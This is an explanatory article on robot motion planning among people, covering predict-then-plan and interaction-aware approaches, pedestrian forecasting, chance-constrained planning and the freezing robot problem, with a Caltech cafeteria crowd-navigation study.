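# Predict-then-plan and interaction-aware robot planning around people

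## How a robot plans its motion among people

Robot motion planning means choosing which path a robot takes, how fast it moves, and when it stops. This is harder around people because they move too, and their movement depends partly on what the robot does. For example, a pedestrian might step aside for a delivery robot, or a driver might slow down when another car starts to move into the lane. Engineers deal with this in two broad ways. In predict-then-plan, the robot forecasts people's motion without reference to its own plan, then chooses a plan that suits the forecast. Interaction-aware planning covers every method in which people's predicted motion depends on what the robot does.

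Suppose a robot car is nearing the end of an on-ramp. A person is driving in the lane it must join, slightly behind it and somewhat faster, and the two cars will collide where the lanes meet if both hold their speed. A predict-then-plan car forecasts that the driver will keep the same speed, so it slows down and joins behind. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, call the behaviour that tends to result from this approach "defensive and opaque". Their own car uses a model of how drivers respond, and it sometimes merges in front because the model predicts that the driver will brake. A third car might plan both vehicles' motion jointly and then carry out its own part of the plan. A fourth, unsure whether this particular driver gives way, might edge towards the lane and watch how the driver responds.

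Human drivers work out together who goes first in a merge. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, describe one case from recorded highway traffic, in which the joining car was ahead of a car in the lane but much slower. The joining driver accelerated while the other slowed, and together these changes determined who would go first. The joining driver then kept accelerating and the other stopped braking, which preserved the gap. Neither driver's speed profile makes much sense as a plan fixed before the other driver acted.

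### States, actions and a horizon that moves

The *state*, $x$, is everything about the present that affects what happens next. Here, that means the positions and speeds of both cars and the layout of the road. An *action*, $u$, is what an agent does during one short time step, such as braking or steering. A model of the dynamics gives the next state from the current state and the agents' actions, so a sequence of actions produces a sequence of states, called a *trajectory*. A *reward* function scores each step, higher for progress and lower for closeness to the other car. Many papers use a *cost* instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed. The *horizon*, $T$, is the number of steps over which the planner adds up the reward.

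A car cannot plan a whole journey in this way because its forecast of other people becomes unreliable within seconds. The usual remedy is receding-horizon planning, in which the car plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step, observes, and plans again. According to Keviczky's Caltech lecture *Receding Horizon Control* (2006), the method was popular early on in the process industries, where hours could pass between control updates and the computer had ample time, whereas a car in traffic has a fraction of a second.

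The robot discards all but the opening of each trajectory it plans, so the trajectory it drives is not any of the planned ones. This can make the system unstable even when the model is perfect and nothing disturbs the system. In a small example that Keviczky gives, planning two steps ahead causes instability, but planning three steps ahead does not. Designers commonly guard against this with a terminal cost, an extra term that stands in for everything beyond the horizon. The merging car needs a similar term because, if its horizon stops short of the end of the ramp, the plan includes no cost for waiting.

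Replanning also lets any robot respond to people after they act. If the driver brakes, the predict-then-plan car detects a wider gap on its next planning cycle and may take it. But the car cannot predict beforehand that its own move would make the driver brake, so it has no reason to make that move.

### Two agents, each with its own reward

A general statement of the problem comes from Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, a summary of several years' work at Berkeley. Dragan treats the encounter as a game between two players, a robot $R$ and a human $H$. The state has three parts, one for the world and one for each player: $x = (x_W, x_R, x_H)$. At every step each player receives a reward that depends on both players' actions:

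$$r_R(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_R) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_H(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_H)$$

The parameters $\theta$ describe what a player cares about, for instance how far a driver will trade comfort for speed. Neither player necessarily knows the other's. Writing $\mathbf{u}_R$ and $\mathbf{u}_H$ in bold for whole sequences of actions, and $x^0$ for the starting state, the robot's total over the horizon is

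$$R_R(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H; \theta_R) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t; \theta_R)$$

and the person's total, $R_H$, has the same form. The difficulty is visible in the notation. The person's actions appear inside the robot's reward and the robot's inside the person's, so the car cannot score a merge without some view of what the driver will do, and the driver is in the same position.

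A robot could try to solve this game directly by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Dragan gives three reasons not to model people this way: the computation is intractable; when the two rewards differ, the game will have many equilibria, and the robot would not know which one the person had in mind; and people do not make everyday decisions by solving games.

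The objection about computation has weakened since 2017, at least for a few cars. *ALGAMES* (2021) presents a game solver fast enough to run inside a receding-horizon loop, with each car planning its own motion and predicting that of the others. The objection still applies to dense traffic. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) say that a main drawback of game-theoretic planners is that computation grows rapidly with the number of agents.

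Having several equilibria is a problem even in the simple merge. "The robot goes first" can be one and "the driver goes first" another, since each side does well to go if the other yields and to yield if the other goes. Peters and Tomlin (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, point out that this leaves each agent uncertain about what the others will do. It is less clear how much harm this causes. In *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025), robots that followed trajectories from different equilibria without replanning collided in most of the tested cases, and replanning did not solve the problem. The *ALGAMES* experiments were more reassuring. The cars deliberately started from very different guesses, but most of the mismatches soon disappeared, sometimes because one order of passing had become physically impossible.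 Both results come from simulated robots running the same kind of planner, which is an easier setting than a robot interacting with a person it doesn't know.

*Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) reports a controlled experiment on how people make decisions when merging. Nine pairs of participants sat at linked simulators, where each person saw the scene from above and controlled one car with accelerator and brake only. They were told to hold their initial speed but avoid a collision. Every trial began on a collision course, and neither car had right of way. Many of the speed traces were triangular, because drivers picked a level of acceleration, held it, and changed it abruptly at a few decision moments. Drivers who continuously adjusted their speed to maximise some reward should have produced smooth curves. Siebinga and colleagues interpret the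 result as people finding a plan that is good enough and keeping it until it no longer works.

The setting was artificial, and each pair merged 110 times against the same opponent, so participants could have learned each other's habits. The result counts against rational models of drivers' second-by-second behaviour, but a rational model that treats the merge as one decision about who goes first could still get the order right. In five of the eleven starting conditions, the same car went first in every collision-free trial, whichever pair was driving. In their later merging model, the same researchers dropped the assumption that drivers are rational reward maximisers throughout the encounter. Each simulated driver still chooses a plan by optimising comfort and speed, but also has a belief about where the other car will be, and replans when the perceived risk of collision crosses a personal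 threshold. The model reproduced the order of merging, the gaps and the style of control fairly well, though it occasionally braked a car to a standstill, which no human driver in the data did.

### What the person's motion may depend on

A planner that does not solve the full game still needs a model of $\mathbf{u}_H$. The main approaches differ in what they allow $\mathbf{u}_H$ to depend on.

Predict-then-plan forecasts people's motion only from what they and their surroundings have done so far. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) defines the standard prediction task as a function from the last few seconds of observations to a probability distribution over the next few seconds. The robot's plan is not an input. Such a forecaster may model how the surrounding drivers react to one another, but it is still predict-then-plan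 because its forecast stays the same whichever plan the robot is considering. *The Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning Automated Driving Systems* (Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lane change in which the planner has three possible futures for the other car and looks for a plan that suits all three. It chooses the cautious plan and never reaches the target lane. In bad cases the robot stops moving altogether, which researchers call the freezing robot problem.

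**The robot's candidate plan.** Here the robot makes a separate forecast for each plan it is considering, a plan-conditioned prediction. The forecast may come from a neural network trained on recorded traffic or from an explicit model of the person's choices. Dragan's version uses the *best response*, the action that serves an agent best given what the other agent does:

$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H)$$

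$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R\big(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R)\big)$$

The upper line gives the driver's best response to any plan the robot might follow, using a reward function that the researchers fitted to human driving beforehand. The lower line picks the plan that scores highest for the robot given that response. The robot then carries out the plan's first action and plans again. This is a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, model, in which one agent commits first and the other chooses its best response.

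The model gets the merging car into the lane, but it assumes that the driver treats the robot's whole plan as settled, including the part that has not happened yet, and responds optimally to it. The triangular speed traces are evidence against this model as much as against the full game, and Siebinga and colleagues list *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) among the work that relies on continuous optimisation. Hagedorn and colleagues also warn that a car is overconfident if it chooses its plan because it predicts that the other driver will brake, and makes no allowance for the driver not braking.

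The robot can instead plan its own motion and predict everyone else's jointly, in one step. If each agent has its own reward, the solution is an equilibrium of the game between them. *Local Non-Cooperative Games with Principled Player Selection for Scalable Motion Planning* (2023) calls this "predict-and-plan", in contrast to predict-then-plan. A simpler version gives the robot and the person the same reward and computes the best pair of action sequences, as though the robot controlled the person too.

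People depart almost at once from a joint plan that assigns them a part, but Dragan found such a plan useful as long as the robot replanned. In an online study, 234 participants each played a route-planning puzzle alongside a robot avatar. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the joint plan as the person moved than when it kept to its original part. A wrong guess about what the other person will do may have worse consequences when merging in traffic than in a puzzle. Hagedorn and colleagues object that there is no guarantee the other driver will follow the joint plan unless the vehicles can communicate and agree on it.

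The last family, often called dual control, also accounts for how the robot's plan affects what it will learn. The robot keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the driver's hidden parameters $\theta_H$, and updates it as the driver acts. In the version Dragan describes, the planner maximises the usual reward plus a bonus for how much it expects the plan to narrow that belief. Edging towards the lane earns the bonus because an attentive driver would brake and a distracted one would not. Acting partly to learn a person's intentions from their reaction is called probing. Other dual-control planners need no explicit bonus because their objective already penalises uncertainty about what the driver will do. Mustafa and colleagues note that these methods typically rest on simplified models of people, which limits how well they work in real traffic.

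Every approach described here except the history-only forecast is interaction-aware planning by the definition given at the start, but some authors classify them differently. Hagedorn and colleagues call predict-then-plan "human leader" and plan-conditioned methods "robot leader", and classify both as sequential planning because the influence runs only one way in each. They reserve "co-leader" for planners that expect people to react but treat the reaction as uncertain and prepare for more than one possibility. *INTERACT* (2026) likewise criticizes plan-conditioned methods for reversing the one-way dependence without removing it.

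According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), an overview of the field, forecasts that depend on the robot's plan make its driving more aggressive, and forecasts that ignore the plan make it more passive. Most developers have accepted the more passive driving. Hagedorn and colleagues found that robot-leader planners are uncommon and that human-leader planners are the most common type among sequential designs. In September 2026, *INTERACT* still described perception, then prediction, then planning as the predominant order in modular driving systems.

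## Forecasting people first and planning second

A predict-then-plan robot runs the same cycle many times a second. It tracks the people nearby, forecasts where each will be over the next few seconds, forbids or penalizes the places they may occupy, and searches for a path to its goal through the space that remains. Then it carries out the first step of that path and starts again.

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with up to five people. A fixed camera located each person 30 times a second. The software turned the forecasts into a grid of 5-centimetre cells, each with a probability that somebody would be there at a given future moment. In one version, the planner tried many random variations on its current sequence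 of controls, scored each for progress and collision risk, and averaged them, giving the best-scoring ones the most weight. It replanned 30 times a second. Speed matters because a person walking at 1.42 metres per second and a robot approaching at 1 metre per second get about 0.24 metres closer in a tenth of a second.

### Three kinds of forecaster

The simplest forecaster assumes that people keep walking as they are. With current position $p_0$ and velocity $v_0$, the constant-velocity forecast is

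$$\hat{p}(t) = p_0 + v_0 t$$

The constant velocity model is surprisingly hard to beat. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) tested it on street and campus recordings of 1,950 pedestrians, forecasting 4.8 seconds ahead. The model's average error was 0.39 metres, against 0.44 and 0.45 for the two leading neural networks that also gave a single forecast. Those networks are now old, but engineers still use the model. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), for example, applies it to pedestrians on straight paths.

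*SANDO* (2026), a planner for unfamiliar surroundings with moving obstacles, forecasts motion at constant velocity even though its tracker also estimates acceleration. The acceleration estimate helps the tracker follow someone who stops or turns, but errors in it would grow quickly in a forecast. An error $\delta a$ in acceleration becomes a position error of $\frac{1}{2}\delta a\, t^2$, while an error $\delta v$ in velocity grows only as $\delta v\, t$. An acceleration error of 0.5 metres per second squared would put the forecast off by 4 metres after four seconds. The drawback of assuming constant velocity, as *DynoSLAM* (2026) points out, is that straight-line forecasts often predict collisions that people would avoid by curving away.

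Goal-driven forecasters start from where a person may be heading. Most use a noisily rational model, in which people favour actions that serve their goal but do not always pick the best one. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, write the probability of an action as

$$P(u_H \mid x_H; \beta, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_H(x_H, u_H; \theta)}}{\sum_{\tilde{u}} e^{\beta Q_H(x_H, \tilde{u}; \theta)}}$$

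Here $Q_H$ scores an action by how well the person can do overall after taking it. For someone walking to a known spot, $Q_H$ is minus the sum of the next step's length and the distance left after it. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the person favours high-scoring actions. To forecast, the robot assigns a probability to each position the person could reach in one step, then repeats the calculation from each of those positions. If the robot does not know the person's goal, it can keep a probability for each candidate goal and update these probabilities as the person walks.

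Learned forecasters are neural networks trained on recorded motion. Some output a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) for each future moment, and others output several trajectories with a probability for each. They output several because people face choices. A forecaster with only one Gaussian tends to average over those choices, as Wang and colleagues explain, and may place a driver halfway between turning right and going straight.

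A learned forecaster can take the robot's motion as an input and still be part of a predict-then-plan system. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) adds the robot's own trajectory to the network's input so that the model can use cues about how pedestrians and the robot interact. If that trajectory covers only motion up to the present, the forecast is the same for every path the robot is considering.

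### From a forecast to forbidden space

Suppose the forecast for a person three seconds from now is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how far it spreads in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point $p$ is from the mean, in units of that spread:

$$d^2 = (p - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (p - \mu)$$

In two dimensions, the points with $d^2 \le -2\ln\alpha$ form an ellipse that contains the person with probability $1-\alpha$. If the standard deviation is half a metre in every direction, the 99 percent region is a circle with a radius of about 1.5 metres. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the radius to 3 metres and quadruples the area. A planner that avoids this region therefore has less floor space to use when the forecast is less certain.

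Many planners limit the probability of collision directly instead, which engineers call a chance constraint. In the version that Fisac and colleagues use, the robot minimises the total cost $C$ of its plan subject to a limit $P_{\text{th}}$:

$$\min_{\mathbf{u}_R} \; C(\mathbf{u}_R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{collision at any step of the plan}) \le P_{\text{th}}$$

Fisac and colleagues limit the probability of a collision over the whole plan to 1 percent. Computing that probability exactly takes too long, so they substitute the highest risk at any single moment. Other planners, including *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025), limit the risk at each moment from the outset. The total risk can be much higher than the risk at any one moment. A 40-step plan with a 1 percent risk at every step has a total risk between 1 and 40 percent, depending on how closely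 the risks at different steps are linked. Fisac and colleagues accept that their approximation is optimistic and rely on replanning to correct the path before the robot is in danger.

With a Gaussian forecast, the limit has a simple form. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, use a constraint that amounts to multiplying the probability density at the robot's position by $A_{\text{col}}$, the area within which the two bodies would touch. Keeping the result below $p_{\text{col}}$ requires

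$$d^2 \ge -2 \ln\left( \sqrt{\det(2\pi\Sigma)}\; \frac{p_{\text{col}}}{A_{\text{col}}} \right)$$

As the forecast spreads, this forbidden region expands, then shrinks and vanishes, because a very vague forecast gives little probability to any one spot. With their settings, a 20 percent limit and bodies 0.2 metres in radius, it vanishes once the standard deviation passes about 0.63 metres. After that, a separate minimum distance from the forecast position keeps the robot away from the person. With a 1 percent limit, the region would last until about 2.8 metres. The same uncertain forecast can therefore block a corridor for a robot with a strict limit and leave it open for one with a looser limit. Some designers also loosen the limit on purpose. *HMPCC* (2025) adds a slack term at each step because uncertainty about people grows along the horizon.

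A planner that limits risk this way needs accurate uncertainty estimates from the forecaster. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested Social-LSTM, a well-known forecasting network, on four sets of pedestrian recordings. With its usual training, the ellipses that should have contained 99 percent of true positions contained about 89 percent on average. A planner using those ellipses would take more risk than its stated limit allows.

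### Lowering confidence when a forecast fails

A goal-driven forecast can go wrong suddenly. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person walks around spilled coffee that is missing from the robot's model. Without the spill, the detour is not a sensible route to the goal, so a robot that relies on its model keeps forecasting a return to the straight line and may plan a path too close to the person.

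Their remedy uses $\beta$. When $\beta$ is zero, the model treats every action as equally likely, and when it is very large, the person always takes the best action. Researchers usually read $\beta$ as a measure of the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model. The robot keeps a belief $b$ over about ten possible values. After each observed action it applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies the belief in each value by the probability that value gave to the action:

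$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) \;\propto\; b_{\text{old}}(\beta) \times P(\text{observed action} \mid \beta)$$

The robot then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the robot gives equal weight to a high and a low value. The person then turns aside, which has a probability of 1 percent under the high value and 10 percent under the low one. This one observation lowers the weight on the high value from 50 to about 9 percent. The next forecast spreads over many more directions, so the robot leaves more room. If the person goes back to walking straight towards the goal, the forecast narrows again. Between observations, the weights also drift back towards even, so old behaviour counts for less.

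To test this, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying among the replayed walks. When the robot's model was complete, adjusting $\beta$ made little difference. In the coffee spill scenario, the adaptive robot generally kept further away from people than robots with a fixed high or low $\beta$, and reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, all three robots kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster. Because replayed walkers cannot respond to a drone, the simulations could not show what happens when people react to the drone.

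Later work has applied the method to other forecasters. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) gives each person a separate $\beta$. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, apply the method to a neural network by multiplying its covariance by $1/\beta$. In their example, a human driver makes an unexpected U-turn, and the robot car detects the possible collision two seconds earlier than it would without the adjustment. Lu and colleagues made the calculation fast enough to run about 125 times a second for one person, or 11 times a second for five. But their robot was too cautious among several people, because the forecasts covered most of the free floor. They made it less cautious by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera detected standing still.

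Fisac and colleagues "assume the human does not react to the robot." They defend this assumption as plausible in some settings, such as when a very light drone patrols a building and tries not to disturb anyone. They add that if people do tend to avoid the robot, it may still benefit, even though its plan did not count on their help. In their problem statement, they also make the robot responsible for keeping its distance, reasoning that the person expects it to do so.

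### What the separation offers

A strength of predicting first and planning second is that the plan does not rely on people's cooperation, such as a pedestrian looking up from a phone, noticing the robot and choosing to give way.

Separating forecasting from planning also makes the system easier to test. Wang and colleagues note that keeping perception apart from later stages helps engineers inspect and debug a driving system, and the same reasoning applies to a separate forecaster. Engineers can score the forecaster on recordings of pedestrians before they have a robot, although a better score does not guarantee better driving. After a near miss, they can check whether the forecast was wrong or the forecast was good but the plan was too risky.

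Forecasting first also takes less computation, because the planner can use the same forecast for every candidate path. Wang and colleagues observe that with plan-conditioned prediction, the computation needed for planning grows with the number of candidates.

### Three different claims about people's reactions

Engineers may leave people's reactions to the robot out of the forecast because they believe that people do not react, that the reactions are small, or that ignoring them is the safe choice. Each of these beliefs needs its own evidence.

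The claim that people do not react to a robot is false in general, though it holds for some people, who may not have seen the robot or may have no reason to change course. Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues (2025), in *PeRoI*, recorded 18,669 pedestrian trajectories at two outdoor sites, including 2,948 near a stationary robot and 260 near a moving one. They labelled the responses by hand and found that some people kept away, some walked past with almost no change, and others turned aside to approach the robot. Lu and colleagues also noticed that people in their room often adjusted to the robot's movements.

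The evidence that reactions are small comes mainly from people walking among other people. Schöller and colleagues found that interactions had no significant influence on most pedestrians' paths, and that giving a network the neighbours' past motion made its forecasts worse. This supports ignoring reactions in open, uncrowded places, but the result averages over many walkers who were never going to collide with anyone. When a car merges or two people reach a doorway together, one person's reaction can determine who goes first, and the robot most needs a good forecast in these encounters.

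Ignoring how people react to the robot is safe if they only react by moving out of its way, because a path that avoids someone who doesn't react will also avoid someone who does. It is also safe if the robot avoids everywhere a person could physically reach, though that is extremely cautious. Otherwise it may be unsafe, because people can reduce the gap by approaching the robot out of curiosity or by stepping aside in the same direction as the robot.

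*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to set safety margins from data, called conformal prediction. Engineers measure how far recorded pedestrians strayed from their forecasts, then choose a radius large enough to cover, say, 95 percent of them. The resulting guarantee holds only if new encounters resemble the recorded ones. Recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car don't support a margin for a car that accelerates, because people will cross differently. Shrinking the margin also lets the car drive more boldly, which changes the pedestrian behaviour the margin was based on. The paper's method starts with a wide margin and revises it in stages, each time allowing for how much the change in driving could alter pedestrians' motion. The guarantee then accounts for people's reactions,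 but it depends on an assumed limit to how strong those reactions are.

Replanning partly makes up for what the forecast leaves out, since the robot can use the space once a pedestrian begins to step aside, just as the merging car can take a gap once it opens. But replanning does not reveal what people would have done if the robot had acted differently. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian approach a narrow doorway, and the robot forecasts that the pedestrian will walk through. The robot stops, the pedestrian walks through, and the forecast appears correct, even though the pedestrian might have waited if the robot had kept going.

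## The freezing robot problem

In the freezing robot problem, described in *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010), the planner rates every path forward as unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres to avoid collisions. A robot that stops for one pedestrian at a doorway loses only a few seconds, but one that waits for every pedestrian in a crowd may never get through. By this definition, a robot is also freezing if it takes a long detour around a crowd that would have let it through. The definition assumes that a workable path usually exists, because stopping would be correct if there were none.

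### How cautious planning leads to a standstill

The argument has four premises:

- The robot forecasts people's motion without reference to its own plan.
- The forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it looks.
- The planner rejects any path with too high a risk of collision.
- The crowd is dense, so every path passes close to somebody.

If all four hold and the crowd is dense enough, every path forward eventually enters a region where somebody might be, so the planner rejects them all.

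Suppose two people have a gap of 3 metres between them, and the robot needs 1 metre to pass through. The forecast has both people keeping their present spacing, but the standard deviation of each person's position grows by 0.25 metres for every second ahead. The planner stays at least two standard deviations away from each of them. At $t$ seconds ahead, each person's band of uncertainty reaches $2 \times 0.25t = 0.5t$ metres into the gap, so the remaining width is

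$$w(t) = 3 - 2(0.5t) = 3 - t$$

Two seconds ahead, the forecast gap is exactly the metre the robot needs, and after that it is too narrow. By three seconds it has disappeared from the forecast, even if neither person moves. A robot that is four seconds away therefore finds no way through. If it could wait somewhere closer, the gap would reappear, because each new forecast starts with little uncertainty. However, there are few safe places to wait in a crowd.

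Some planners don't follow this pattern. For example, the constraint that Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues use eventually lets a robot proceed when the forecast is very vague.

An obvious remedy is to make the forecast more certain. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes several attempts. Some researchers built more detailed models of how individuals walk. Du Toit and Burdick held the spread of the forecast constant at the level of sensor noise, reasoning that the robot would replan anyway. In the example, a constant standard deviation of 0.25 metres would leave a 2-metre gap however far ahead the robot looked, so the robot would drive through.

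### Why better forecasts are not enough

Trautman and Krause make the stronger claim that the quality and uncertainty of individual forecasts "have little to do with" freezing. Suppose two people are walking side by side towards the robot with 0.8 metres between them, and the robot has a perfect forecast with no uncertainty. The gap is still too narrow, so the planner rejects it, even though the two people would have moved apart if the robot had kept coming. Trautman shows recorded pedestrians walking shoulder to shoulder until they notice someone coming the other way, and then spreading out.

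Trautman also gives a formal version. Let $c$ be the cost of a robot trajectory $\mathbf{x}_R$, made up of its length plus penalties for collisions, and let $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_1, \dots, \bar{\mathbf{x}}_n$ be the exact future trajectories of $n$ people. The lowest cost the robot can achieve is

$$J^*_n = \min_{\mathbf{x}_R} \; c(\mathbf{x}_R, \bar{\mathbf{x}}_1, \dots, \bar{\mathbf{x}}_n)$$

Each extra person takes up floor space, and nobody moves aside to make room. Trautman concludes that the cost of the robot's path rises without limit as the room fills. Uncertainty can only raise it further, because it spreads each person's possible positions over more of the floor. Better forecasts may let the robot cope with a somewhat denser crowd, but at some density it will still freeze.

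The proof does not give that density, and its "perfect" forecast is accurate only if the robot stays out of the way. An accurate forecast of what would happen if the robot advanced would include the gap people would make for it, but that would be a plan-conditioned prediction. The claim is therefore about forecasts that ignore the robot's plan, and it assumes that people are willing to make room.

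### Interacting Gaussian processes

Trautman and Krause address this problem by forecasting the robot and the people together, using a method called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole trajectories. A function called the kernel sets how closely a person's positions at different moments are related, and so how smoothly they are likely to walk. Trautman fitted the kernel to recordings of pedestrians. If the robot knows where a person is going, it treats the destination as an observation of their final position, which narrows the forecast along the whole route. The robot also has a Gaussian process, tied to its own goal.

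The method multiplies these separate forecasts together, then multiplies the result by an interaction potential $\psi$:

$$p(\mathbf{x}_R, \mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_n \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \psi(\mathbf{x}_R, \mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_n) \prod_{i \in \{R, 1, \dots, n\}} p(\mathbf{x}_i \mid z_i)$$

Here $z$ stands for all the observations so far, $z_i$ for those of agent $i$, and $Z$ rescales the total probability to one. The potential contains one factor for every pair of agents at every time step. In the form that Trautman plots, the factor for two agents a distance $d$ apart is

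$$1 - \alpha\, e^{-d^2/(2h^2)}$$

The constant $h$ sets the safety margin, and $\alpha$, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets how strongly the potential discounts near-collisions. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the factor is 0.01 if two agents are in the same place, about 0.40 at a distance of $h$, and about 0.87 at $2h$. The factors multiply over time, so three steps at distance $h$ reduce a joint future to about 6 percent of its original weight. Futures with near-collisions become improbable, and the remaining ones include some in which two people move apart and the robot passes between them.

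The robot finds the most probable joint future, carries out its own next step, and then replans. The software approximates this by sampling many sets of trajectories, one trajectory per agent, and weighting each set by its potential. Covering the possibilities thoroughly is impractical because, as Trautman (2017) estimates in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, it requires on the order of $2^{2nT}$ samples for $n$ agents and $T$ time steps. For five agents and ten steps, that is about $10^{30}$ samples.

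Trautman considered forecasting people's responses to a given robot plan instead, but rejected a model in which everyone gives way because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, the robot adjusts its path too. If a person keeps walking straight, each new observation lowers the estimated probability that they will yield, and the robot eventually goes around them. The model's potential is a hand-crafted function of distance, though. In *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) object that such functions capture only simple interactions, and they learn the joint distribution from data on people instead.

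Trautman first tested the method on recordings of people outside a university building in Zurich. The planner received the start and goal of a real pedestrian who had walked through an oncoming group. Over ten such walks, its paths averaged about 370 pixels in length, against 378 for the pedestrians. A planner with separate forecasts averaged 403, usually because it went around the group. The people in the recordings had made room for a person, not a robot, so this test could show only that the joint planner predicted the gap.

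### The cafeteria study

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the method in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime, so that people could respond to the robot. The robot had to cross 6 metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain, at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Between five and thirty customers were usually present. Signs at the doors warned them about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave. Customers had barely noticed an earlier, slimmer version, so the researchers gave the robot the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

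Overhead cameras tracked the crowd. The planners considered only the five people most likely to collide with the robot, which let them replan about ten times a second. Over roughly three months, the researchers recorded 488 runs. They counted a run as unsafe if the operator had to make an emergency stop because the robot came within a metre of a person or wall and a collision seemed imminent.

| Control method | How it treated people | Runs | Unsafe runs |
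|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative planner | Separate forecasts, several possible destinations each | 126 | 63% |
| Interacting Gaussian processes | Joint forecast, one destination each | 89 | 28% |
| Multi-goal version | Joint forecast, several possible destinations each | 108 | 19% |
| Reactive planner | Half-second forecast, robot drives straight ahead | 80 | None, by design |
| Human remote control | Driver's judgement | 85 | None |

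The noncooperative planner had more detailed forecasts of individuals than the basic joint planner, yet it was unsafe more than twice as often. Growing uncertainty cannot explain this, because the noncooperative planner used only the most probable trajectory for each person. The result therefore supports the stronger claim that good individual forecasts are not enough. But ignoring uncertainty may also have led the robot into close calls, and the study did not separate the two effects.

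Trautman and colleagues explain that the noncooperative robot had trouble finding a path through the crowd, so it tried to creep along the walls but could not steer precisely enough to avoid them. They count this as freezing because the manoeuvre was unnecessary. So the 63 percent figure is a rate of emergency stops, many of them beside walls, and does not measure how often the robot stood still. The same planner might have done better in a room with more space around the edges.

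Both planners were unsafe more often in denser crowds. The noncooperative planner was unsafe in more than half of its runs at densities as low as 0.3 people per square metre, and in more than 80 percent at 0.55 and above. The multi-goal joint planner stayed below 30 percent up to a density of 0.65. Above 0.8, where people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all five of the joint planner's runs were unsafe. Human drivers also found those crowds extremely difficult.

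The reactive planner drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed it calculated to be safe. Above 0.55 people per square metre, it froze, meaning it stopped moving forward until the crowd thinned. This was partly because it could not steer around anyone.

Trautman, who had developed the joint planners, decided when to make each emergency stop. He also followed within a few metres of the robot, so customers may have been reacting to him. The exact ratio between the planners is therefore unreliable, though only a strong bias could explain the whole difference between 63 and 19 percent. *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) notes that several other studies have since reproduced the freezing problem.

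### Stops that only look like freezing

One cafeteria customer stood in front of the robot and moved around with it as it turned in place, searching for a clear path. The robot was right not to drive forward because the customer did not intend to make room.

A deadlock between two polite agents also differs from the freezing robot problem. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian both stop at a doorway to let the other through. Either could go safely if the other kept waiting, so they only need a way to decide who goes first. A frozen robot, by contrast, may stay put for as long as people keep coming. Two agents can also get stuck while moving, by repeatedly stepping to the same side. They are already responding to each other, so a joint forecast may not help if it rates passing on the left and on the right as equally good. Game theorists would describe this as a choice between equilibria.

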